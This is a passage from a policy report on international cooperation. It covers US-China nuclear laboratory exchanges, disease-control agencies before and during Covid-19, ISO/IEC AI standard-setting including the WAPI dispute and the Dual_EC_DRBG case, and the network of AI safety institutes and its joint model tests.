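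The American laboratories had less freedom. The State Department authorised contacts in July 1994 but limited them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the scientists to make sure they followed American policy on China. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker complains that his laboratory lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of the supervision.

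The two sides held workshops from 1996 and started joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting software could work together to protect nuclear material. American scientists hoped that success there would eventually let them discuss the safety of the weapons themselves.

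### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it widened the inquiry to possible spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some about six other warheads.

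The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported that investigators suspected a scientist at Los Alamos, and the government then named Wen Ho Lee as the man it had fired there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. After months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The *Times* later admitted shortcomings in its coverage.

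A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage for the director of central intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also pointed out that contacts between laboratories could benefit safety and non-proliferation, and called for a separate assessment of their benefits and drawbacks.

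American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories. Hecker stresses that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He is hardly neutral, since he led the laboratory for most of the period in question. But the Jeremiah panel's findings also do not show that the exchange programme was the source of the leak. The informant had come forward before the programme's first workshops.

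The case for caution does not depend on espionage, because an agency can guard every secret document and still teach a rival a good deal about how to run a laboratory. Hecker himself thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories worked, including how they trained researchers and combined experiments with computer models. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies used to maintain weapons without testing them. However, the official programme covered only the protection of nuclear material, and China also learned from students, returning scientists and published research.

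### The attempt to start again

By late 2003 relations between the two governments had improved. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker he wanted to resume the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security administration, supported a new programme. He could get the Bush administration to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. He eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it. But the Cox report had also humiliated Qian and Hu personally. Chinese media had repeated its claims, and even friends and relatives of the country's leading weapons scientists had come to believe that the scientists' achievements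 were stolen.

The letter would have cost no money and revealed no secrets. Scientists on both sides wanted to resume work and still trusted each other enough to meet, but they could not restart the programme while their governments disagreed over what to say about the past.

### The ties that lasted

Some contacts continued. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterparts on civilian nuclear energy, and one of its commissioners visited China in 2001. In 2005, American laboratories returned to the China Institute of Atomic Energy for another demonstration. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. They later agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, and it opened in 2016.

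China's weapons laboratories mostly stayed out of this work. Hecker believes they learned some of the new security practices from the civilian institute, but concedes that the Americans could not tell how much, because they no longer had direct contact with the laboratories. Official ties therefore lasted best at civilian sites, where both governments had fewer secrets to protect.

Hecker also kept meeting Chinese weapons scientists after he moved to Stanford University in 2005. Their workshops covered nuclear terrorism and North Korea's weapons, and both sides passed what they learned to their governments. China sharply restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013, so most of the meetings took place in Beijing. The scientists could compare assessments but had no mandate to install equipment or inspect a storage site.

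Official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security has since broken down as well, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit (NTI, 2026). In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue on the subject at the training centre that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

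## Disease control agencies: US and Chinese warnings before and during Covid-19

The US and Chinese Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC and China CDC) had worked together for more than fifteen years when Covid-19 appeared. In 2013 they responded quickly and openly to a new strain of bird flu. In January 2020 their directors spoke within three days of the first public statement about the outbreak, but Chinese government laboratories held back the genetic sequence of the virus for another week, and no American team went to help.

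### What the agencies built after SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in southern China in November 2002 and killed 774 people worldwide. The Chinese government did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, nearly three months after the first known case.

US CDC and China CDC signed a memorandum of understanding in 2002, according to China CDC's *U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, and SARS made their cooperation urgent. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (2019) describes how US CDC helped China's national influenza centre build up influenza surveillance from 2004. US CDC also began supporting a two-year Chinese course that trains people to investigate outbreaks. In 2006 the two countries' health ministries started a joint programme on new infectious diseases, with an office inside China CDC in Beijing (CDC's *China*).

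American doctors stationed in China helped train more than 2,500 Chinese public health staff, according to Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The two countries worked together against Ebola in West Africa from 2014, and 24 of the Chinese experts sent there were graduates or students of an outbreak course that was part of this training.

### Bird flu in 2013

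At 1:10 a.m. on 26 February 2013, a doctor at a Shanghai hospital reported that two of its pneumonia patients were from the same family and that one might have infected the other. By 2:30 a.m. the hospital's managers had phoned the local disease control centre to ask for investigators, according to *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019*.

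On 29 March China CDC confirmed that three people had caught H7N9, an influenza virus not previously reported in humans. China notified WHO on 31 March, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013). *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* dates the confirmation to 31 March and the notification to 1 April. By both accounts, China notified WHO within two days of confirming the cases. It then reported new cases daily for the rest of the first season.

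Chinese scientists immediately released the virus's genetic sequences on GISAID, an online platform for sharing influenza data. Within a few weeks, researchers used them to make and test candidate vaccine viruses, according to the article *GISAID*. The influenza centre also sent the virus itself to WHO's partner laboratories and other qualified laboratories worldwide. From 18 to 24 April, experts from the United States, Europe, Australia, Hong Kong and WHO joined Chinese officials on a mission to Beijing and Shanghai and published their findings.

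US CDC sent two epidemiologists to help China CDC analyse its data and design studies, while two senior Chinese scientists spent three months at US CDC learning a new sequencing method. Staff from both agencies also published research together, including *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China* (Xu, Havers and colleagues, 2013), which reported tests on 20,739 samples from people with flu-like illness in the affected provinces. Only six were positive, which suggested that the virus was not spreading widely without being detected.

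The exchange was fast only after China CDC had a laboratory result, a month after the hospital's call. H7N9 was also an easier virus to be open about. It did not spread steadily from person to person, and by early May no human case had appeared outside China, so other countries had little reason to restrict travel. Influenza scientists also already had a platform for sharing data and a WHO partner laboratory in Beijing.

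### The cuts in Beijing

The US CDC's staff in China had fallen from 47 (8 Americans and 39 Chinese) to 14 (3 Americans and 11 Chinese) by December 2019. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) dates the higher figure to March 2019, and Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* dates it to January 2017.

The largest cut, 11 posts, was in an HIV programme and had little to do with detecting new diseases. But the programme that trained outbreak investigators shrank from four Americans and ten Chinese staff to five Chinese staff and no Americans. Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China CDC, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September (KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*).

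She left during a bitter trade dispute, but money was part of the reason for the cuts. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Congress had given US CDC about $600 million for work on new diseases worldwide, and the money ran out in 2019. In January 2018 a senior official had told staff that the programme would shrink to ten countries, not including China.

### January 2020

The dates below come mainly from Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) and Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020).

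| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of pneumonia |
| 3 January | Robert Redfield, director of US CDC, emails and then speaks to Gao Fu, his counterpart at China CDC. China CDC sequences the virus. China's National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish without permission |
| 4 January | Redfield emails Gao an offer of laboratory and epidemiology specialists |
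| 6 January | Redfield and Alex Azar, the US health secretary, repeat the offer in an official letter |
| 8 January | Redfield and Gao speak again |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genetic sequence |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 27 January | Azar repeats the offer to Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission |

In their early contact, Gao insisted that people had caught the virus only from animals at a Wuhan market. In a second call, on 8 January, he became emotional and told Redfield that the virus had infected medical workers and was passing between people, according to two unnamed people who had heard Redfield's version. China's official timeline records only a discussion of "technological exchanges and cooperation". According to National Review, Gao later said in an interview that scientists had already suspected human-to-human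 spread but lacked evidence.

Redfield told the US Senate that the two agencies had "very good interaction" at a scientific level, which he distinguished from dealings between the governments (South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020)). But neither country has disclosed a reply to any of the three offers. In February, one employee each from the US CDC and the National Institutes of Health finally went to China with a WHO mission.

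The sequence became public because Zhang Yongzhen, who led the Shanghai laboratory, ignored the order not to publish. His team had sequenced the virus on 5 January and warned the authorities that it was probably contagious. On 11 January his Australian research partner urged him to release the data, and he agreed. The next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification".

### Would more Americans in Beijing have helped?

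An American inside China CDC probably could not have warned Washington before the end of December, because even Gao learned of the cases from the internet. In the following week, a trusted American colleague might have heard that the agency had sequenced the virus, or that on 6 January it had raised its emergency level to the second highest. But China CDC kept this change secret even from many of its own staff. Tom Frieden, a former director of US CDC, told Greenberg only that more staff might have provided information earlier.

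The calls also weaken this explanation. If the account of 8 January is right, Redfield knew that the virus was passing between people 12 days before China said so publicly, yet he raised no public alarm. US CDC had issued its lowest level of travel alert for Wuhan on 6 January and did not raise it until 22 January, although it began screening passengers from the city at three American airports on 17 January. An extra American in Beijing would have helped most by supplying data that Redfield could cite openly, since he could not easily base a public warning on a private call that might get Gao fired.

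The staff cuts therefore probably left the United States with less detail and perhaps delayed its information by some days, but they do not explain why the sequence stayed secret. US CDC and China CDC have since resumed joint training, and more than 100 instructors attended a recent workshop in Beijing (CDC).

### An agency that knew but could not tell

China CDC had no authority to issue public warnings. It answered to the National Health Commission, which in its 3 January order also told laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over to designated institutes. Commission officials later said they had wanted to keep the samples safe and have four laboratories check each other's results.

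By the early hours of 5 January, three state laboratories had each worked out the full sequence. After Zhang published his, they worked overnight, sent theirs to the commission for approval and released them within about a day. So they had been waiting mainly for permission, which the commission could give quickly once secrecy had become pointless. Checking the sequences could explain only a short delay. The Associated Press estimates that around 600 people caught the virus during the week of waiting. During that week, a scientist in Thailand who had partly sequenced the virus from a sick traveller had no published sequence to compare it with.

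The agency was also partly responsible for the delay, apart from the order. Several people told the Associated Press that China CDC researchers wanted to publish their papers first, and the agency promoted staff for publishing in prestigious journals. Its experts also insisted on verifying a Wuhan laboratory's sequence before that laboratory could publish. Some of its researchers sincerely doubted that the virus spread easily between people, so the agency would have passed on some mistakes even if it had been completely open.

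Still, lack of authority best explains the delay from 3 to 11 January. Chinese scientists had released the H7N9 sequences at once in 2013, so the country had the skill and the contacts to do it. A direct line between two agencies is of limited use if one of them needs permission to share what it knows. The planned US-China channel on AI incidents could have the same problem.

### What Wuhan did not report

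Local failures to report explain the earlier delay. A commercial laboratory had assembled most of the genome by 27 December and told officials in Wuhan. National policy required the city's hospitals to report unusual pneumonia cases directly to China CDC, but they did not. In Shanghai in 2013, by contrast, a hospital had called the disease control centre within an hour and a half.

On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for "spreading rumors", and national television repeated the warning. "Doctors in Wuhan were afraid," the political scientist Dali Yang told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The city's health commission gave no updates from 6 to 10 January, while the local legislature met. On 11 January it reduced its count from 59 cases to 41, and it reported no new infections until 17 January, after a provincial meeting had ended. A team from Beijing visited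 during this period but did not publicly challenge the figures.

Wuhan's mayor said the law barred the city from releasing information without approval from above. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the national order of 3 January makes his claim plausible. Local officials may have stayed silent because they feared both giving superiors bad news and speaking publicly without permission. Their silence cannot explain why sequences were withheld, because China CDC in Beijing had one by 3 January.

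Improving the link between the two national agencies might have achieved little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a warning must pass from a doctor to a city official, then to a national agency, then to a foreign one. If each of the three senders has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, the warning reaches the foreign agency about 51 per cent of the time. If fear lowers the city official's chance to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 13 per cent. Making the national agency perfectly reliable then raises it only to 16 per cent.

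A channel that bypasses the city official would help much more, and in 2019 one arose by accident. Someone leaked the Wuhan health commission's internal notice within 12 minutes of its release on 30 December. Chinese journalists confirmed that the notice was genuine, and a user of ProMED, an American online service that collects outbreak reports, posted a translation of one of their articles. WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post.

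### The treaty that already applied

Throughout these weeks, China and the United States were parties to the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 countries. As the regulations stood in 2020, a country had to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. It then had to keep supplying "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results where possible. WHO could also ask a government to verify unofficial reports within 24 hours.

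WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China reported 44 cases two days later. WHO officials then repeatedly asked for patient details and got little. In recordings that the Associated Press obtained, Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, complained that China was providing the minimum the law required and that WHO could do little about it. WHO had no power to investigate inside a country without its consent or to punish it for withholding information. Its officials praised China publicly, apparently to persuade it to share more data, while privately worrying about losing access.

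It is therefore hard to blame the agencies' failure on their arrangement being non-binding. Binding regulations required China to report the same outbreak to WHO, and Chinese authorities withheld information from WHO too. The regulations still had some value. China had used them to report H7N9, and in 2020 it answered WHO's request in two days, whereas WHO had waited months for a report on SARS. Better laboratories and leaks on social media probably explain part of that improvement.

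A stricter treaty might have done more if it had let foreign inspectors enter Wuhan uninvited, but China would have had to accept that rule in advance. A country that reports an outbreak also risks losing trade and travel immediately, while much of the benefit of an early warning goes to other countries. On 30 January 2020 WHO declared an international emergency and advised against limits on travel and trade. The next day the United States suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous two weeks.

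## Standards bodies: how experts from rival countries write common AI rules

Chinese and American experts write AI standards in the same international committee, where each country has one vote. A standard is a document describing a common way of doing something, such as encrypting a wireless signal or managing AI risks. The committee has agreed on basic AI terms and on how companies should organise their risk management. These are mostly coordination problems, but standards can still cause bitter disputes when one country's companies stand to gain from them.

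### From proposal to published standard

The committee belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations that bring together national standards bodies. The United States is represented by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, and China by the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency.

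The joint rulebook of ISO and IEC describes how their committees write standards (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new project normally needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them must nominate experts. The experts form a working group and write a draft. National bodies comment on it, and the experts revise it until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial issue, but such opposition does not give a group a veto.

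The draft then goes to a 12-week vote, usually followed by a six-week vote on the final text. Every national body can vote, even if it has not joined the committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without a technical reason.

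If only 35 participating members vote, nine votes against defeat the draft, because nine is more than a quarter of 35, even though the other 26 members make up more than two-thirds. The United States or China would need eight allies to block a standard.

A draft standard that fails a vote can still be approved later. ISO/IEC 29500, a format for office documents, failed its first vote in 2007. National bodies met to address the comments and then had 30 days to change their votes. The draft passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against, according to Quality Digest.

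### Who the experts speak for

National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity. An engineer can therefore concede a technical point without committing their country, whose national body votes later. ISO and IEC still recommend that experts keep in close contact with the bodies that appointed them, so they are not isolated from national interests. Chairs and project leaders, however, must set aside their national positions.

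The American position on a draft comes from an advisory group of specialists. According to AAMI, an association that works on medical device standards, the group's administrator sends the position to ANSI, which passes it to ISO. The State Department does not have to negotiate the text. Chinese and American experts may have similar freedom in a working group, but China's vote is closer to an official act because its national body is part of the government.

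### The committee on AI

ISO and IEC created their AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. An early ISO/IEC membership list has 22 voting members, including the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom. By December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members and had published six standards, according to ISO. ANSI runs its secretariat, and its chair, Wael Diab, will serve until the end of 2027 (ISO's page on the committee). Outside organisations such as the European Commission and the OECD can comment and propose new projects but cannot vote.

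Diab told ANSI that 35 countries voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI concepts and terms (ANSI, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization*, 2022). A country gives up little by accepting a common definition, and its companies and regulators can understand foreign documents more easily.

ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by setting out how a company should manage its AI systems. A comparison published by NIST shows that the standard's clauses cover assessing risks, deciding how to treat them, assessing a system's impact and monitoring the system in operation. The company also documents the data, tools, computing power and people it uses. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard.

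ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management process. It does not limit what a model may be able to do, list dangerous capabilities that every frontier developer must test for, or specify test results that should stop a release. Suppose two companies find that their new models can help an attacker break into computer networks. One judges the risk acceptable and releases its model, while the other holds its model back. Both could meet the standard if they followed and documented a suitable process.

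Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that standards bodies had focused on AI in general rather than on frontier safety. They had started with terminology and then turned to management, while measurement and product testing needed more work. She suggests dividing the remaining work among different groups of countries. Like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, because thresholds depend on values and on how much risk a country will accept. The United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents. A global committee could develop shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

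Fort's division makes agreement easier but leaves the hardest problem unsolved. An agreement among like-minded governments would not bind Chinese companies, so American companies could argue that a threshold for stopping releases would make them hold back while their rivals went ahead.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO and IEC standards are not binding on their own, but trade law gives them some weight. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that sets mandatory rules for products must use any relevant international standard as a basis for them, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A government that prefers its own method may therefore have to defend it in a trade dispute.

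The article leaves governments considerable room, because national security is one of the aims the agreement recognises. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to an AI model that customers use only as an online service.

National and regional laws can give standards more direct force. Fort explains that a voluntary standard can become binding when policymakers cite it in regulation. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally cites one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. As with the Basel standards, the legal force comes from domestic law, and that force gives companies and governments a stronger reason to fight over the wording.

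### China's wireless standard

In the early 2000s, China wanted wireless equipment sold in the country to use WAPI, a security method developed by the Chinese company IWNCOMM. Foreign companies such as Intel objected because only Chinese companies had access to the technology, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with them. According to *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* (Updegrove, 2006), the dispute escalated until Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, intervened in 2004. China agreed not to make WAPI mandatory and tried to make it an international standard instead.

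WAPI competed with 802.11i, a Wi-Fi security standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based engineers' organisation. In February 2005, China walked out of a meeting in Germany after ISO moved WAPI to a slower procedure, InformationWeek reported. Both proposals entered a fast-track vote that October.

ISO's members voted on the two proposals separately and announced the result in March 2006. About 86 per cent supported 802.11i and 22 per cent supported WAPI. Some members objected that the Chinese had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms. They also worried that it would not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment (InformationWeek).

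Chinese officials blamed the IEEE, which had circulated arguments against WAPI during the five-month vote. Several members complained of intense lobbying. *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused* quotes a Chinese standards group that accused the IEEE of "dirty tricks including deception, misinformation, confusion and reckless charging". China's appeal alleged a conspiracy, insults and threats, but the state news agency's report gave no details, according to *China Accuses U.S. Group of 'Conspiracy' in Wireless Standards Battle* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006). In June, the Chinese delegation walked out of the meeting ISO held in the Czech Republic to hear the appeal (*More WiFi*, Route Fifty, 2006).

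The lobbying may have lost WAPI some votes, but it probably did not decide the result. The proposal won only eight votes, far short of the two-thirds it needed, and its rival was already common in laptops. The secrecy of WAPI's algorithms was also a good technical reason to reject it, because outside experts could not properly check its security without seeing them.

Some members wanted to combine parts of WAPI with 802.11i, and the IEEE offered to work with China on this. China would have had good reason to accept if the only goal had been a common standard, but its home market was large enough to make a separate standard worth something to its companies. ISO's vote to approve 802.11i also made it harder for China to defend a mandatory WAPI rule under trade law. China proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC again in 2009. IEEE 802, the group responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, replied that China's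 evidence did not show serious security flaws in existing wireless networks. China withdrew the proposal in 2011.

### NIST's suspect random numbers

The United States damaged trust in its own standards work through Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. NIST included the method in its official guidance with the support of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, and an ISO standard also included it.

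The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number *r*. It publishes most of the digits of *rQ* as its random output and uses *rP* to produce its next secret number. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person could guess the few missing digits of *rQ*, multiply the result by *e* to get *rP*, and then predict all the later output. Nobody else could tell from the two points whether anyone knew *e*.

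In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, but it advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from its guidance. It had taken neither step after the 2007 warning.

A foreign expert who knows this history could reasonably ask who helped NIST design a test for AI models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's CAISI can now test models in classified settings with evaluators from across the government. Secrecy may be necessary for some tests, such as those involving weapons. But other countries are more likely to trust a proposed standard if they can see the reasons for each choice and run the test themselves.

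### Matching two national documents

Agencies can avoid negotiating a common text by making a crosswalk, which matches their existing documents item by item. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, and AI Verify combines a testing framework with software for running some of the tests. The crosswalk was the first that either government had completed with another government, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI).

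The crosswalk lists the items in the Singaporean document that are relevant to each outcome in the American one. One outcome, Govern 1, is that an organisation has effective policies for managing AI risk. NIST (2023) matches it with items on transparency, safety, security, fairness and several other subjects. A company that already uses one framework can see which parts of its work also count towards the other. IMDA (2023) hoped this would reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements.

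The two documents do not match perfectly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that NIST's framework has no testing software, so the agencies had nothing to match with AI Verify's technical tests. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and matches 212 actions that NIST suggests. Nineteen of them correspond at least partly to the same Singaporean item on accountability, so a company that has completed that item has not necessarily carried out all 19.

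NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which also lists crosswalks with Japanese and Korean guidance, warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. A crosswalk is also not mutual recognition, because neither agency promises to accept the other's tests. AI Verify does not even give a system a pass or a fail. The agencies finished the first crosswalk within nine months of the publication of NIST's framework, partly because neither had to change its own rules. American and Chinese agencies could write a crosswalk between their published guidance without sharing secrets.

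### AI agents and the pace of new models

In 2026, CAISI introduced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. AI agents are systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using other software. Edwards reports that the initiative aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another. CAISI also asked for public comments on draft practices for automated testing, part of the testing guidance that AI safety institutes produce. ANSI could propose some of this American work to the international committee.

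Setting standards internationally is slow. ISO and IEC normally cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. The standard periods for voting and comments add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time to write and revise the text. The AI committee published its standard on basic terms in 2022, five years after the committee was set up.

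Leading AI companies release new models every few months. A company that releases one every four months would release nine in the 36 months allowed for developing a standard, and 15 in the five years that ISO and IEC typically take between revisions. A standard that names a particular test could be out of date before it is published, because the test may be too easy for new models. A common format for reporting incidents should last longer, since it depends less on what the models can do.

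Committees can also move faster by publishing a working draft as a technical specification while they negotiate a full standard, or by skipping the committee's round of comments if the experts already agree. These shortcuts save time, but they cannot resolve conflicting interests, as the fast-track vote on WAPI showed.

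## AI safety institutes: bilateral memoranda and the international network

Government institutes in nine countries and the European Union have run joint tests of AI models and agreed on a guide to one common kind of testing. They have done much less to decide when institutes should share what they know about a particular model with each other. The British and American institutes rely on companies to give them models voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

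### A memorandum, a statement and a network

The United Kingdom and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to a British government taskforce on advanced AI. In April 2024, the American and British governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would jointly develop tests for advanced models. The following month, a larger group of governments released a statement of intent on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul.

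On 21 November 2024 the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The members promised each other very little. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they "plan to" advance research and share the most relevant results "as appropriate". They also plan to work towards common testing practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". This wording lets a member share no results if it judges none appropriate to share. The other two aims are to help develop shared ways of interpreting test results and to offer information and tools to countries at all levels of development.

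Unlike the securities regulators' memorandum, the mission statement has no rules on confidentiality. An institute that sends a company's test results to nine others therefore gets no assurance from the statement about how they will use the results.

Neither China nor India is a member of the international network. A group of Chinese organisations had launched a "Chinese AI Safety Network" by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had little government involvement and had published little about its work. India hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, where the international network planned to meet.

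### What the institutes can demand

The members have very different powers and budgets. Araujo and colleagues compared several of them in October 2024.

| Body | Regulatory powers | Main activities | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | None | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| US institute | None | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 |
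| Japanese institute | None | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Regulates the EU's AI market | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |

The British institute has the money and staff to test frontier models but cannot require a company to provide one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take legislation. It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, so companies do benefit from cooperating.

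The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers that the British institute lacks, and its membership in the network may make companies more cautious with the other institutes. A developer that volunteers a model to the British institute has to consider whether the findings could reach the AI Office, which can act on them. Bank supervisors and securities regulators have less of this problem because they all have legal powers over the firms they oversee.

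### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test shortly before the San Francisco launch. It was a pilot on one foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

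Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, on how well evaluations work in different languages. They presented it in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Participants assessed the effectiveness of the models' safeguards, the quality of their refusals, and the evaluators. They had common guidelines for translating the prompts and annotating the responses.

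Checking the evaluators matters because a poor one can show a difference between languages that does not exist. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and an automated grader labels 98 per cent of the English answers correctly but only 85 per cent of the Telugu ones. The measured refusal rate would be about 88 per cent in English and 78 per cent in Telugu. An institute that trusted the grader would conclude that the model was less safe in Telugu, while one that had Telugu speakers grade the answers would disagree.

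The third test covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The EU AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Network published the findings in July 2025, when its directors met in Vancouver. Australia and Canada also led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content, the Australian government reported.

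Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an agent's score also depends on which software tools the testers give it and how they set up the computer it works on. Two institutes can therefore test the same model on the same task and get different results.

The United States helped lead the first test, but the published lists of participants in the second and third include every member except it. The American institute was still in the Network, since it sent representatives to the Vancouver meeting. The change of president in January 2025 may explain its absence from the lists, although the institutes presented the second test only about three weeks later and must have planned much of it before the change.

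### New names and aims

In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a new mandate. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains CAISI's continued membership in similar terms, saying that it takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and promising that it will keep advocating for American interests.

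The British institute also changed its name in 2025, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. In December, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

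The members also changed how they described their purpose. In 2024 they said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways "to minimize harm", though they also mentioned its benefits. By 2026 they wrote about trust and the confident adoption of AI. Dropping "safety" from the name probably made it easier for CAISI to stay, given how NIST justifies its membership. The practical work changed less, and the members kept developing common testing methods, as they had since the pilot.

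### What the members agree about testing

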